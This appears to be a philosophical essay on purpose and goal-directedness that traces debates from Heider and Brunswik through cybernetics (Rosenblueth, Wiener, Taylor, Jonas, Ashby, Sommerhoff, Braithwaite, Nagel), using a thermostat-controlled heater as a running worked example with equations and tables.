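Egon Brunswik went to the other extreme and proposed a "psychology in terms of objects". He wanted psychologists to find out which objects and results an organism can attain fairly accurately, by perceiving or acting, under varying circumstances. He considered it much less important to find out how the senses, nerves and muscles bring this about. Heider admired the programme and thought it would uncover regularities that students of stimuli and responses had neglected, but he objected that an inventory of attainments cannot completely explain any one of them.

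He also argued that purely distal determination is impossible. It would mean perceiving without any stimulation of the senses and acting without any contraction of the muscles. It would also leave the outcome undetermined, because if distant surroundings alone determined perception, nothing would settle which of the many surrounding objects a person perceives. The same is true of the heater. If one room is at 15 °C and another is at 22 °C, the law that the heater gives more heat when "the room" is cold doesn't settle which room it responds to. That depends on where its sensor is.

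Brunswik conceded that the relation between an organism and distant objects is only more or less probable, since unexpected causes can always interfere. Heider likewise held that the steps of Hobhouse's running man depend on their result in most cases but not all.

A reading lamp beside the heater's sensor is an interference of this kind. Suppose it keeps the sensor 5 K warmer than the room and adds almost no heat to the room as a whole. The sensor's temperature now needs a symbol of its own, S:

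S = T + 5

C dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + G(r − S)

When somebody switches on the lamp, the room is at 19 °C and the sensor soon reaches 24 °C. This is above the setting, so the heater shuts off. The room cools for about two hours and twenty minutes, until it is at 15 °C and the sensor is back at 20 °C. Below that the heater starts again, and the room settles at

T = [k T_out + G(r − 5)] / (k + G) = 28.5 / 2 = 14.25 °C

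The steady states with and without the lamp are as follows.

| Outside | Lamp | Room | Sensor | Heater power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | off | 19 °C | 19 °C | 1.9 kW |
| −10 °C | off | 18.5 °C | 18.5 °C | 2.85 kW |
| 0 °C | on | 14.25 °C | 19.25 °C | 1.425 kW |
| −10 °C | on | 13.75 °C | 18.75 °C | 2.375 kW |

The proximal law, that the heater supplies 1.9 kW for each degree its sensor is below 20 °C, is true in every row. The distal law, that the heater keeps the room within 1.5 °C of 20 °C, is true only with the lamp off, because it depends on the mediation between the room and the sensor. Here that means the sensor must be as warm as the room.

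Part of the distal order survives even with the lamp on, since a ten-degree drop outside still lowers the room's temperature by only half a degree. So an observer who never saw the lamp switched on or off would still find that the heater held the room steady, though at a surprisingly low temperature.

A stronger response would not solve the problem. In the steady state, each degree by which the lamp warms the sensor lowers the room's temperature by G/(k + G), or 0.95 of a degree, and each degree of change outside moves it by k/(k + G), or 0.05 of a degree. These fractions sum to one, so increasing G makes the room less sensitive to the weather but more sensitive to the lamp.

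The pair of equations therefore shows what the single equation did not, that the heater's response depends directly on S and depends on T only because S normally follows T. The occupants presumably care about the room, but neither equation represents this.

### Many paths to one end

Heider (1958) returned to the subject in *The psychology of interpersonal relations*, a study of how people understand one another in everyday life, where he distinguished personal from impersonal causality. As Shang, Dong and Chen (2025) explain in *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider's early social cognition*, different circumstances produce different effects in the impersonal case. In the personal case, someone uses different means in different circumstances to reach the same effect, a pattern known as equifinality. The heater stuck at 1.9 kW fits the impersonal case, and the working heater comes much closer to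 the personal one.

The scheme needs only a present aim, like the setting on the heater's dial, although Shang and colleagues describe the goal as having a causally backward influence on the choice of means.

Equifinality can't mark a separate kind of causation, because the tank of water at 20 °C shows as much of it as the working heater. Heider's definition of personal causality was in any case narrower. As Malle and Ickes emphasise, it covered only what a person brings about intentionally. Sadness at the thought of a dead brother comes from within the person, but it counts as impersonal because nobody intends it. Varied paths to one end are evidence of an intention, but they can mislead.

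Malle and Ickes also find a lasting ambiguity in the book. Heider wanted both to build a scientific theory of social behaviour and to describe the concepts ordinary people already use. If the distinction belongs to the second project, it may accurately describe how people see causes without showing that there are two kinds of cause.

People readily see intentions. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and almost all the viewers described the shapes as living agents. But Malle and Ickes caution, citing Heider's autobiography, that he had planned the film as a story about a bully and a pair of lovers or friends, so the viewers may have understood a story rather than invented one.

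In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) tested equifinality more directly. In one of five experiments, participants watched short videos of two robots that didn't look human, only one of which showed signs of equifinality. They attributed more selfhood to that robot when answering questionnaires about qualities such as agency, experience and intelligence. But the other four experiments found the same effect for signs of efficiency, learning, sensitivity to context and an effect on the surroundings. A single cue also raised ratings of most of the other qualities, including ones for which it was no evidence. The fact that people see personal causality in a machine is therefore a poor reason to think the machine contains a special kind of cause.

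People may use more than one notion of cause. On one view, A causes B if B would not have happened without A. On another, A causes B only if a physical connection runs from one to the other. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) argues that both notions are psychologically real, and that people's judgments shift towards one or the other depending on whether they explain something by its function or by its mechanism. Neither notion is reserved for things with purposes, since both apply to the heater. Its power would have been lower at a lower setting, and a circuit connects the dial to the heating element.

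The philosopher James Woodward's work on explanation suggests a better account of the difference. On his view, roughly, A causes B if an intervention on A, meaning a change made from outside, would change B. By this standard, both the sensor's temperature and the room's temperature affect the heater's power. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) holds that true causal claims can still differ in stability, which is how far they continue to hold when other conditions change. If somebody puts a lamp beside the sensor, the claim about the sensor still holds but the claim about the room's temperature does not. The switch to a gas boiler has the opposite effect, since the claim about the room can still hold after the old circuit is gone.

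Woodward also uses the idea of conditional irrelevance, which means that once some facts are fixed, others make no further difference. Once the sensor's temperature is fixed, the heater's power is the same whether the room or the lamp warmed the sensor, so a proximal variable makes distal details irrelevant. A distal variable can also make proximal details irrelevant. Once the rat has pressed the lever, the count is the same whichever paw it used.

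For machines like the heater, proximal and distal determination are the same kind of causation described with different variables. The choice of variables is not arbitrary, because experiments show which ones yield constant functions and under what conditions. Personal causality in Heider's full sense also includes an intention, and Malcolm and Goldman disagreed about whether an intention is a further physical fact about a person.

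## Purpose defined as negative feedback, and its critics

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. He and Bigelow then wrote an article with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defined purpose in a way meant to let an observer look for it in torpedoes, cats and people by the same method.

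### Watching from outside

The method treats the object under study as a closed box. Input is any outside event that modifies the object, and output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. The observer studies the output and its relation to the input, and ignores what is inside. For the heater, this means recording the temperature at the sensor and the heat output without looking at the circuit diagram.

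The method suited a comparison of animals with machines because things with very different internal structures can behave alike. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, stresses that the comparison concerned only behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues openly acknowledged the differences in structure, noting, for example, that a television receiver builds up its image with effectively a single cone, while the human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods.

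"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts any change of an object with respect to its surroundings as behaviour. It divides behaviour into active and passive, active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback, and feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object the source of the energy in its output? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown object or a soaring bird |
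| May one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful, such as lifting a glass to drink | Purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour as it goes on? | Teleological, such as a machine steering by a lamp it is meant to hit | Non-teleological, such as a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the behaviour extrapolate? | Predictive, such as a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

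Prediction can be of a higher or lower order. The cat has to foresee only the path of the mouse, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also foresee the path of the stone, and using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict at all, because smell gives it information only about distance. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

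Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels so that the outcome has no direction. A clock has a purpose for its maker and moves in an orderly way, but it isn't moving towards any specific final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works, because it can also fire at random. They did, however, call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

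### When the correction comes too late

Feedback can also make a machine miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers by the light of a moving target and overshoots when the target turns. The light then makes the machine turn back even more strongly, so it overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the target.

To see how this happens, suppose the machine measures once a second how many degrees its heading is off target, and turns back by g times that error. Each error is then (1 − g) times the one before. If the machine starts 10 degrees off, the errors in successive seconds are as follows.

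| g | Start | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

In every row the machine turns to oppose the error it has just measured, but the error grows when g is greater than 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this as badly damped feedback becoming positive for certain frequencies of oscillation. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the machine in the direction it is already moving.

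Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw a similarity between badly damped machines and patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. This similarity led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

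The patient is also a problem for the definition. He is plainly trying to drink, although he always spills the water before the glass reaches his mouth. So feedback bringing him to his goal can't be what makes his movement purposeful.

### What the definition claims

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to such a condition. Purposeful behaviour is also teleological if it is controlled by the error, which is the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

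The word "interpreted" appears in both parts of the definition, which gives no rule for choosing between interpretations. The heater's power, 1.9(20 − T), can be read as a response to an error measured from 20 °C, but it also equals 1.9 + 1.9(19 − T), a constant 1.9 kW plus a response to an error measured from 19 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the room's final condition is 19 °C, so the definition of a goal supports 19 °C, while the dial setting supports 20 °C. An observer who waits for the cold spell can see that the final condition changes and the 20 °C reference doesn't, but choosing 20 °C for that reason means the goal is no longer a final condition.

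Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because, they said, it rests on our awareness of voluntary activity. A person who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. Stimulating the motor regions of the brain produces movements without triggering a purpose. They called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. If so, it is a fact about processes inside the person, which their own method does not examine.

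"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also allows purposeful behaviour without it. Nahas reconciles the two claims by taking a signal at the start to be enough for purpose, whereas teleological behaviour needs continuous correction. This works for the paper's example of a snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not for its example of a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. The person who aimed the machine received a signal from the object but the machine never did, so it is hard to see how the machine differs from a gun.

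"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the idea of a cause that comes after its effect. It defines teleology as opposed to non-teleology, not to determinism, and calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this last claim unnecessarily radical, since treating the purpose as a final state already makes it an effect and not a cause.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticized the definition term by term. (He is not the Charles Taylor who wrote *The Explanation of Behaviour*.) He observed that under this definition, a motionless object counts as behaving if the things around it are moving. A boulder in a river would be an example, since the water next to it is always changing.

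Taylor also noticed that "correlation", on which the definition of a goal depends, appears only once and is not explained. The word ordinarily means some mutual relationship between two things, but it can also mean, more strictly, a constant relationship between kinds of thing, such as the one between the two hands of a clock. Taylor thought Rosenblueth and colleagues had the looser meaning in mind, which would let almost anything count as a goal. For example, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a final condition exactly correlated in time with another event, but nobody supposes that breaking down then was its goal.

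Requiring negative feedback may not exclude such cases, even though nothing about the New Year corrects the clock. Taylor restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal. He wrote that an object is under its control when the effects of the object's behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. If this is the same idea, as he claimed, the feedback can exist before anyone has specified the goal, and someone must still specify it.

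Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the same volume of the journal, this time without Bigelow. They complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper. But Nahas notes that they gave up one restriction by accepting that purposeful behaviour could be passive, like the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel.

This concession was larger than it looks. The question about energy was already awkward. A torpedo carries its own fuel and is active, but an electric heater takes all its energy from the socket, so under the literal definition it seems to be passive, unless "input" means only the signal from the sensor. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, another early cybernetician, held in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that energy was irrelevant and that information went round the circuit. Dropping the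 restriction allows the heater to count as purposeful. But if a compass needle is purposeful because it settles in line with the earth's field, it is hard to exclude the iron filings that James contrasted with Romeo.

They did not concede the main point. They argued that if purpose is to have a place in science, it must be recognisable from the act, not from speculation about the nature of whatever performs it. They also denied that a machine's purpose is merely its designer's. Their example was a radar-controlled gun designed to seek enemy planes. If the gun seeks and destroys the commanding officer's car as he drives by, its purpose surely differs from the designer's.

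The example shows that a machine can pursue something nobody wanted it to pursue, but not that the gun was pursuing the car. The gun could equally be described as always following a radar echo, which usually came from a plane and this time came from a car. The record of inputs and outputs fits both descriptions, as it did with the lamp beside the heater's sensor.

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that the reply had cleared up some of the difficulties and that he should have given his own account of purpose, but he denied that leaving it out had weakened his criticisms. He now defined behaviour as purposeful when the agent desires something and behaves in a way he believes will bring it about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that an agent need not observe his own behaviour to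 find out his purpose, even if he may have to observe other people's behaviour to find out theirs.

He also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry's own provisional definition in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* was closer to Taylor's, because it called an action purposive when the action was determined by its agreement with what the agent expected.

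So each side had conceded something, but not the point at issue. Rosenblueth and Wiener still thought that purpose was a kind of behaviour, and Taylor still thought that nobody could single out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His account deals easily with the patient who spills the water, because the patient has the desire and the belief. But it also implies that a machine has no purpose unless it has desires and beliefs, and the account doesn't explain what would count as having them.

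Psychologists in the same decade also debated whether negative feedback really explains purposive behaviour or tautologically restates older notions, as Cordeschi describes in *Purpose, feedback and homeostasis* (1987). The work on the cerebellum suggests that negative feedback can explain something, because it predicts how movement will go wrong when the damping fails. But it explains how a hand reaches the mouth while assuming that the mouth is the goal. William Powers (1978), whose own theory of purpose was quantitative, remarked that none of the qualitative arguments had settled the issue of inner purposes.

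### A goal that is not there

"If a goal is to be attained," Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote, "some signals from the goal are necessary". This is true of a torpedo, whose target gives off sound or light. But a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is acting purposefully, and so were the alchemists who spent centuries looking for a philosopher's stone that never existed. An absent mouse gives off no signals, and nobody can reach a correlation in space with a stone that doesn't exist.

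Taylor raised this kind of case in 1950. The philosopher Israel Scheffler took it up in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and called it the difficulty of the missing goal-object.

One could try to rescue the definition by saying that the signals came earlier. This covers Koffka's rat, which had fed at the same spot before, but not the alchemist. One could also say that the signals come from something present, such as the smell round the mousehole. But then the goal seems to be the smell or the hole, and a cat that has reached the hole should be satisfied.

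A better reply drops the signals from the goal and keeps the error, which is the difference between the goal and the actual state. Even an ordinary heater set to 20 °C receives its signals from the room, which is at 19 °C, and not from its goal. It can also be set to a temperature the room never reaches. Suppose a heater with a maximum output of 3 kW is set to 40 °C on a night when it is 0 °C outside. The room warms to 30 °C and stays there, with the heater at full power. An observer might take it for a heater with no sensor that is stuck at 3 kW. But on an evening when it is 15 °C outside, the room settles at 38.75 °C and the power falls to 2.375 kW, which shows that the temperature controls the heater. The same control was in place on the cold night, so in this sense the heater was directed at 40 °C then too.

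The reply works because 40 °C is a possible value of a quantity the heater already senses. The alchemist has no sensor or setting for the philosopher's stone, only a description of it. A defender of feedback would need to explain how a description can serve as a setting. That may well be possible, but the 1943 paper doesn't attempt it.

Scheffler considered a different repair, on which behaviour is directed at a goal if it would reach that goal in a suitable range of circumstances, whether or not it does so this time. The cat's crouching would get it a mouse if there were a mouse. Philosophers who developed this idea called such behaviour plastic. Scheffler objected that the definition counts too many things as goals. The heater brings the room to about 19 °C in a range of circumstances, and so it also brings the mercury in a thermometer on the wall to a certain height and keeps the butter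 on the table soft. These effects would count as goals too, although the heater responds to neither the mercury nor the butter.

He therefore explained some cases by learning. On this account, the cat crouches at the hole because crouching at such holes has brought it mice before. The explanation relies only on earlier events, so it holds even if the hole is empty. It also removes the surplus goals, or at least those that played no part in the learning. Crouching may always have flattened the carpet too, but that isn't why the cat learned to crouch.

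This is close to von Glasersfeld's remark, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, that past experience guides us when we look for our keys, and it has the same limit. The heater and the torpedo have learned nothing, so on this account they have no goals of their own. The first alchemist had never found a philosopher's stone. He had presumably learned that looking for things often turns them up, but that explains why he searched, not what he was searching for.

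### Carrying out a purpose and having one

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas made a more basic objection, that a servomechanism carries out a purpose but doesn't have one. A torpedo that turns to follow a ship is carrying out the purpose of the people who fired it, who want the ship to sink. It does this very well because the receptor that detects the ship is linked to the effector that moves the rudder. For Jonas, the torpedo would have a purpose of its own only if the outcome mattered to it.

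Jonas thought that outcomes do matter to living things, because they have needs. An animal must constantly take in material from outside to survive, so it can't be indifferent to whether it finds food. In his view, sensing and moving don't amount to purpose without an interest in the outcome.

Nahas develops this into a general criticism of cybernetic accounts, which took the purposes of artefacts as their model. An artefact has a purpose only because someone who makes or uses it has one, so this can't be the only kind of purpose there is.

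A cybernetician can answer that the gun that destroys the officer's car isn't carrying out its designer's purpose. Jonas could accept this and add that it isn't carrying out anyone's purpose. The gun doesn't do what its designer wanted, but that doesn't mean it wants anything itself.

A more effective answer is to build a machine with something like needs. At the end of the 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter made small wheeled "tortoises" that steered by light. A tortoise with a full battery turned away from bright light, but as its battery ran down it began to approach the light, and a bright lamp in its hutch led it back to recharge. The machine's own condition therefore determined its goal, and pursuing that goal kept it running. McCulloch's *Recapitulation* recalls a similar idea in physiology, that demands on the body can change the value at which it tends to hold a variable.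 On this view, having a purpose means having an inner feedback loop whose setting depends on outer loops, the outermost of which keep the system in working order.

It is a good reply, because it offers a physical account of what Jonas said was missing. Jonas can still answer that the tortoise doesn't depend on its own activity in the way an animal does. If its battery goes flat, Walter can recharge it a week later, but an animal that stops feeding itself soon ceases to exist. The cybernetician can then ask why that matters. If the difference is only that animals are more fragile and can't be switched off and on again, it is a physical difference, and a sufficiently fragile machine would share it. If Jonas means that the animal feels its need, he has moved from behaviour and chemistry to experience, and no list of inputs and outputs will settle whether a machine could feel need too.

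Carl Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) that Jonas in the end based his claim that teleology is real on phenomenology, the study of first-person experience, and not on scientific explanation. Sachs agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed, but thinks more recent work on how organisms maintain themselves can succeed within science.

### Where the loop is

Taylor, Scheffler and Jonas asked whether feedback was enough for purpose, but they paid little attention to what feedback is. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, remarked that both sides had accepted the concept on more or less intuitive grounds. The critics had mainly attacked the closed-box method and the use of the word "teleological". Wimsatt argued that feedback is hard to define because whether a system contains a loop can depend on how one divides it into parts.

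The heated room illustrates this, with the room and the heater as the two parts. One degree of extra warmth lowers the heater's power by 1.9 kW, which would eventually lower the room's temperature by 19 degrees if nothing else responded. The loop gain is the product of the effects once around the loop, here −19. This feedback reduces the effect of the weather by a factor of 1 + 19, or 20, so a ten-degree drop outside lowers the room's temperature by only half a degree.

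A single equation can describe the room and heater together as one system. It has one variable and one rule for how that variable changes, so the system has no separate parts for a feedback loop to run between.

The air and the walls can also be treated as separate parts. Warmer air loses more heat through the walls, and this loss cools the air, so they too form a negative feedback loop. The loop remains when the heater is stuck at 1.9 kW, and it brings the room to a steady 9 °C. By this division, a hot stone cooling on a windowsill also has negative feedback.

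The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had seen the difficulty in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Someone interested in principles, he wrote, will find feedback wherever two things affect each other. A practical engineer will object that this puts feedback in an ordinary pendulum, between its position and its momentum, and will want to see an actual wire or pipe. Ashby thought the exact definition was never important. That was probably right for his purposes, since he was studying whole systems and could work from their equations. But the definition matters a great deal to anyone who defines purpose by feedback, because the pendulum has a purpose under the broader definition but not under the engineer's.

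The engineer's preference is reasonable for the electric heater, which someone can unplug and remove. It helps less with the ceramic heater, whose resistance rises as it warms, because the same piece of material both senses the temperature and gives out the heat. One can still separate its resistance from its heat output on paper, but then it is hard to say why one shouldn't do the same for the pendulum.

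The closed-box method makes the problem worse, because the observer must decide where the box ends. If the box is the heater, the loop runs out through the room and back, and the observer can find it by watching inputs and outputs. If the box is the whole house, the weather is the input and the heat leaking through the walls is the output. A cold spell raises the leak by the same amount whether the house contains the heater or the big tank of water, so the observer can't tell whether there is a sensor inside. Wimsatt later argued that evolved systems in particular may need to be divided into parts in several complementary ways. If so, a biologist looking for the feedback in an animal may have no single right place to draw the lines.

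## Purpose as stability and plasticity in the equations

Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) had already defined goal-seeking by how a whole system moves, so his test does not depend on where anyone draws the loop. Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel proposed similar definitions between 1947 and 1961. If one of these definitions works, we can tell from a machine's equations of operation whether it is goal-directed.

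### Stability

Ashby considered systems whose present state settles what happens next, so that each variable has an equation of the form

dx_i/dt = f_i(x_1, …, x_n)

From any starting point the system follows one path, and all the paths together make up its field. To test for stability, one first marks off a region D of possible states. The field is stable in that region if

x(0) in D implies x(t) in D at every later time t

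This means no path that starts in the region ever leaves it. A resting state is a point at which every f_i is zero. When the equations are linear, stability is quicker to test. Each solution is a sum of terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), and the system is stable if no λ has a positive real part.

Let x be the number of degrees by which the heated room is above 19 °C when it is 0 °C outside. Then dx/dt = −2x, so λ is −2 per hour and the room is stable. If an electrician connects the sensor the wrong way round, so that the heater gives an extra 1.9 kW for each degree above 19 °C, λ becomes +1.8 per hour. An excess of half a degree then grows to three degrees in an hour.

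Ashby called a stable system's return to its resting state "goal-seeking", and he applied the term to a pendulum as well as a thermostat. He borrowed an example from McDougall, who had contrasted a billiard ball, which stays wherever one puts it on a table, with a guinea pig, which runs back to its hole however one pushes it. Ashby thought the example could hardly have illustrated stability more clearly. A billiard ball in a bowl would also return to its resting place after a push, though it would not go round an obstacle.

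This is the main difficulty for definitions of this kind. Three ordinary things pass Ashby's test as easily as the heater does:

- A ball in a bowl of thick syrup rolls slowly to the bottom from any side. With the right syrup it obeys dx/dt = −2x, the same equation as the room.
- A pendulum swinging in air comes to rest at the lowest point of its arc.
- A litre of water containing 0.1 mole each of acetic acid and sodium acetate has a pH of about 4.76. Adding 0.01 mole of hydrochloric acid lowers this only to 4.67, because the acetate takes up nearly all the added hydrogen ions. In an unbuffered solution that started at the same pH, the same dose would lower it to about 2.

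Ashby would not have minded, since he said he meant nothing metaphysical by "goal-seeking". But the heater stuck at 1.9 kW also passes the stability test. Its λ is −0.1 per hour, so the room still returns to 19 °C after someone airs it, only more slowly. The two heaters differ when the weather changes, which Ashby's scheme treats as a change in a parameter, not a movement within the field.

Choosing the region is another problem. For living things, Ashby based the choice on what they need to survive. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps certain essential variables within physiological limits, such as blood glucose between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and he identified adaptive behaviour with stability in the region those limits define. The equation for the room has no such limits, so whoever applies the test must choose them.

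### A machine that changes its own equations

Ashby wanted to explain learning, which ordinary stability does not do. A kitten may at first walk straight into a fire, but later it sits at a comfortable distance. He proposed that such a system has two kinds of variable:

dx/dt = f(x; a)

While x remains within certain limits, a stays constant. When x reaches a limit, a jumps to a new value, chosen at random. If the new equation is unstable, x soon reaches a limit again and a changes again. The changes stop when the system reaches a value of a that keeps x within the limits. Ashby called this ultrastability. If each new value has a probability p of working, the system goes through 1/p values on average, counting the one it keeps.

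Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, which had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled a current to the other three. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, a stepping switch replaced some of the unit's connections with others whose values came from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. In one test of a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection, and the magnet swung to its limit. The first new setting brought it back to the centre. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked.

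Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the wrong sides of an aeroplane's controls. The automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the plane turned over. A homeostat would do the same at first, but once the roll became large, it would change its connections until the plane was level. The heater with the reversed sensor could also recover if a part reconnected its sensor at random whenever the room went outside 15 to 25 °C. If each try had an even chance of being right, the heater would need two tries on average.

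Ultrastability excludes the ball in the bowl, because an upturned bowl does not reshape itself. It also excludes an ordinary heater, so it cannot be what makes the heater goal-directed. But it may include some things without goals, such as a loose stone on a steep slope, which tips and slides from one position to another until it lodges in one that holds. Each new position changes the stone's equation, and the changes stop only when the equation is stable.

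### Matching the response to the circumstances

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a definition that does separate the working heater from the stuck one. He called the relation directive correlation. Let c be an earlier circumstance that affects both the surroundings and the system's response. Write E(c) for the resulting state of the surroundings, R(c) for the response and F for a later outcome. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings with respect to F if

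- (R(c), E(c)) leads to F for every c in some set of possible circumstances, and
- (R(c), E(c′)) does not lead to F when c and c′ are different members of the set.

In the room, c is the arrival of mild or cold air, E is the resulting outside temperature (0 or −10 °C, respectively), and R is the power at which the heater settles (1.9 or 2.85 kW, respectively). F is the outcome that the room settles between 18 and 20 °C. At a fixed power P, the room settles at T_out + P/k, so pairing each outside temperature with each power gives four possible results.

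| Heater power | 0 °C outside | −10 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 kW | 19 °C | 9 °C |
| 2.85 kW | 28.5 °C | 18.5 °C |

Both of the working heater's pairs lead to F, and both mismatched pairs miss it, so the heater's power is directively correlated with the weather. The two outside temperatures must be far enough apart for the response to matter, because if they differed by only a degree, a mismatched pair could also lead to F. The stuck heater supplies 1.9 kW whatever the weather, so its power is not correlated with it. The heat flow from the tank of water at 20 °C is directively correlated with the weather, since it varies just as the working heater's power does.

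Ashby took Sommerhoff's idea of directive correlation seriously enough to rewrite it in set theory, in journal entries from 1958 and 1959 listed on the index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

Braithwaite, a philosopher, proposed a simpler test in a 1947 paper and again in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He considered all the sets of circumstances f in which a system that starts in state e reaches a goal Γ:

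Φ = { f : the system, starting from e in circumstances f, reaches Γ }

He called Φ the variancy, and a system's behaviour is plastic if its variancy has more than one member. Suppose again that Γ is a room between 18 and 20 °C and that f is a steady temperature outside. With the working heater, the room settles at 19 + 0.05 T_out, so the variancy runs from −20 to 20 °C if the heater can supply 3.8 kW. With the stuck heater, it runs from −1 to 1 °C.

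Both heaters are therefore plastic, and so is the ball, whose variancy includes every push too weak to send it over the rim. But the working heater's range is 20 times as wide as the other heater's, so the width of the range may be more informative than whether a system is plastic.

Braithwaite also asked how anyone comes to know the variancy. Someone who has deduced it from causal laws can predict the outcome from those laws, so explaining the behaviour by its goal adds little. Such an explanation is useful to someone who has learned from experience that the goal is reached in many circumstances but does not know how. The person who guesses what the heater will do when a child leaves a window open is in this position. On this view, a purposive explanation of the heater is true, but an engineer with the equation does not need it.

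Plasticity also interests philosophers with less deflationary aims. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* uses Braithwaite's concept to define a kind of goal-directedness that mainstream physicalists would probably say does not exist.

### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) treated a goal-directed system as one in which some changes compensate for others. Suppose a system with variables A and B is in a goal state, and a disturbance changes A to A′. If B stayed the same, the system would no longer be in a goal state. The system is goal-directed if, for a range of such disturbances, B changes to a value B′ for which (A′, B′) is a goal state. The table above shows this for the room, with the temperature outside as A and the heater's power as B.

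Nagel described the outward signs of a goal-directed system as plasticity, the ability to reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistence, the ability to adjust when something threatens to keep it from the goal. Bedau shows in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl has both. Nagel himself admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the concept useless.

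His remedy, taken from Sommerhoff, was to require the variables to be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this test because its displacement from the bottom fixes the force that pushes it back, so the two cannot vary separately. The pendulum fails in the same way. In the buffered solution, the law of mass action ties the concentration of hydrogen ions to the ratio of acetic acid to acetate.

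It is less clear which variables Nagel meant. Bedau tries several answers, and each one lets in too much or too little:

- If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the air temperature that alters the band's length vary separately.
- If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. The kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water are a genuine example of two such forces.
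- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnet and gravity fail, but so do the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the state of the blood.
- If the restoring force must be independent of the disturbance, almost every genuine case fails, because compensating for a disturbance means depending on it.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had criticised Nagel's earlier account, and Nagel revised it in his Dewey Lectures of 1977. He now said that the disturbing and compensating variables must be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. For example, the arms of a Watt governor can have any spread at any engine speed until the governor is connected to the steam engine. Their spread then depends on the engine's speed, but no law of nature by itself ties the two together.

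Being able to disconnect a heater's sensor does not distinguish the heater from a marble in a bowl because, as Bedau replies, one can also take the bowl apart. If somebody slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back any more, since the restoring force depends on the bowl's shape as well as on gravity. The sideways force on a small ball of mass m on a gentle slope is about −mg h′(x), where h(x) is the height of the surface at x and h′(x) is its slope. By reshaping the surface, a potter can change the force at a given point to almost any value, just as an electrician can rewire a heater to give any power at a given temperature.

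The test also depends on how detailed the equations are. In the room's equation, P = G(r − T) at every moment, so at 19 °C only one power is possible and the heater fails Nagel's test. A real heating element takes time to warm up, and a better model adds a second equation:

τ dP/dt = G(r − T) − P

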